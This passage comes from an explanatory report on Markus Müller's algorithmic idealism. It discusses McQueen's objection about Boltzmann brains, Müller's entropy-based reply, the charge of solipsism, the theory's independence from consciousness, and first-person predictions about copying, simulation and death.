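McQueen also objects to Müller's treatment of Boltzmann brains. The insect's self state includes signs of the table's edge in its nervous system, even if the insect has not noticed them. A Boltzmann brain's self state might likewise include signs of the chaos around it, for example in the outermost cells of the brain. Chaos would then be the natural continuation of that state, and P would assign it a high probability. Müller could define self states to exclude such traces, but McQueen thinks this would be ad hoc, since its only purpose would be to get the right answer.

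Müller answered with a fact about disorder. Let S measure the disorder, or entropy, of a system, and let A be the brain and B its surroundings. The information that they contain about each other is:

I(A:B) = S(A) + S(B) − S(AB)

In the most disordered arrangements, the entropy of the whole is the sum of the entropies of its parts, so the mutual information I(A:B) is zero. Nearly all Boltzmann brains with a given self state are close to this limit. Their surroundings are random, and neither the conscious nor the unconscious part of the brain contains any significant trace of them. An ordinary brain does contain such traces, because it formed by interacting with its environment. Your memory of your kitchen resembles your kitchen, which is why your past is a good guide to what you will see there tomorrow.

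This is a good reply to a cosmologist who argues from the number of Boltzmann brains, because nearly all of those brains lack the traces McQueen describes. But it does not tell you whether your own self state has them, because you know only its conscious part. Some possible self states share that conscious part but also contain hidden signs of approaching chaos, and Müller accepts that chaos would be likely for someone in such a state. He cannot dismiss these states because few Boltzmann brains have them, since on his theory the number of brains does not determine anyone's chances.

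McQueen and Müller agree that the theory needs further work on what its probabilities mean and on how people should form expectations when they know only part of their self state, as everybody does. Müller does not think that either point requires changing the postulates. McQueen's first objection seems more serious, because it is uncertain what the second postulate asserts until "you" has a clearer meaning.

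### Whether other people exist

In 2019, Müller called his approach "methodological solipsism" because it starts from a single first-person point of view. In *Algorithmic Idealism*, however, he calls it "maximally non-solipsistic" because it implies that every possible self state exists. Both descriptions are fair, but no solipsist could accept the theory, because these infinitely many states include those of every possible person.

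But this kind of existence is not very comforting, because the self states of people nobody ever meets exist in the same way as your friend's. Someone who worries about solipsism wants to know whether the friend sitting by the fire is having the experiences she appears to be having. Müller's answer depends on the agreement between first-person and third-person probabilities, which he has proved only for a friend who lives for ever and forgets nothing. The theory avoids solipsism, but it gives us less assurance about the people around us than realism does.

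### Whether the theory needs consciousness

Algorithmic idealism does not require consciousness, and its postulates would work the same way if no conscious creature were possible. Müller treats consciousness as a property of some self states, and P depends only on the pattern of bits. You have a self state even under anaesthetic, and he also applies the theory to a video camera filming Times Square and to the whole Earth.

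For this reason *Algorithmic Idealism* denies that the theory is a form of idealism. The theory does fit this report's definition, because it makes first-person states basic and derives the physical world from them, but "first-person" implies very little if a camera can have such a state. Berkeley and Kastrup hold that reality consists of experience, whereas Müller holds that it consists of mathematical patterns. His theory does not explain why any pattern should be conscious, so he cannot use the main argument for modern idealism, which is that it makes consciousness easier to understand.

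### Predictions that only one person can check

Most of the theory's distinctive predictions are about what somebody will experience after being copied, simulated or killed, and nobody else can check them. Müller argues that we can trust these private predictions if the same theory makes successful public ones. This is reasonable in principle. Astronomers have never visited the centre of a star, but they trust their theories about it because the same theories succeed elsewhere.

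But public predictions can support algorithmic idealism only if they favour it over realism, and so far they do not. Müller designed the theory to agree with any computable physics in ordinary situations, so a realist with the same physics predicts the same observations. The ratio used in the example of Roxanne's fuel gauge is therefore 1 here. Müller replies that he can explain why the laws of nature are simple, which realists usually just assume. This would be an advantage if he had shown that a world with simple laws was likely to appear, but he has proved only the much weaker guarantee of 2^(−K).

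The theory could gain stronger public evidence. Müller hopes to derive some features of quantum mechanics from a version in which observers can forget. In a preliminary result, an observer sometimes returns to an earlier self state, unknowingly repeats an experiment, and as a result sees correlations that exceed Bell's limit. He admits the result rests on too many assumptions. A finished theory could also fail, for example by predicting that the laws of nature fluctuate in ways nobody has observed.

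A private observation can be evidence for the person who makes it, just as Schwitzgebel's defeats at chess were evidence for Schwitzgebel but not for Moore. But waking up in the simulation would be poor evidence, because if you had died and the computer had created somebody new with your memories, that person would have exactly the same experience. The copies of Alice have a similar problem. Somebody was certain to see ten red doors, whichever theory is true. The person who sees them can count this in favour of Müller's rule only if she already accepts that Alice had some chance of becoming her rather than one of the others, which is the claim McQueen questions.

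Müller mentions dying as a private experiment that everybody will perform. Some versions of his theory imply that a person who dies leaves one world, perhaps for another, rather than becoming unconscious forever. Anyone who went on having experiences after dying would have learned something important. But Müller expects death to erase much of a person's memory, so they might not remember what they had been testing.
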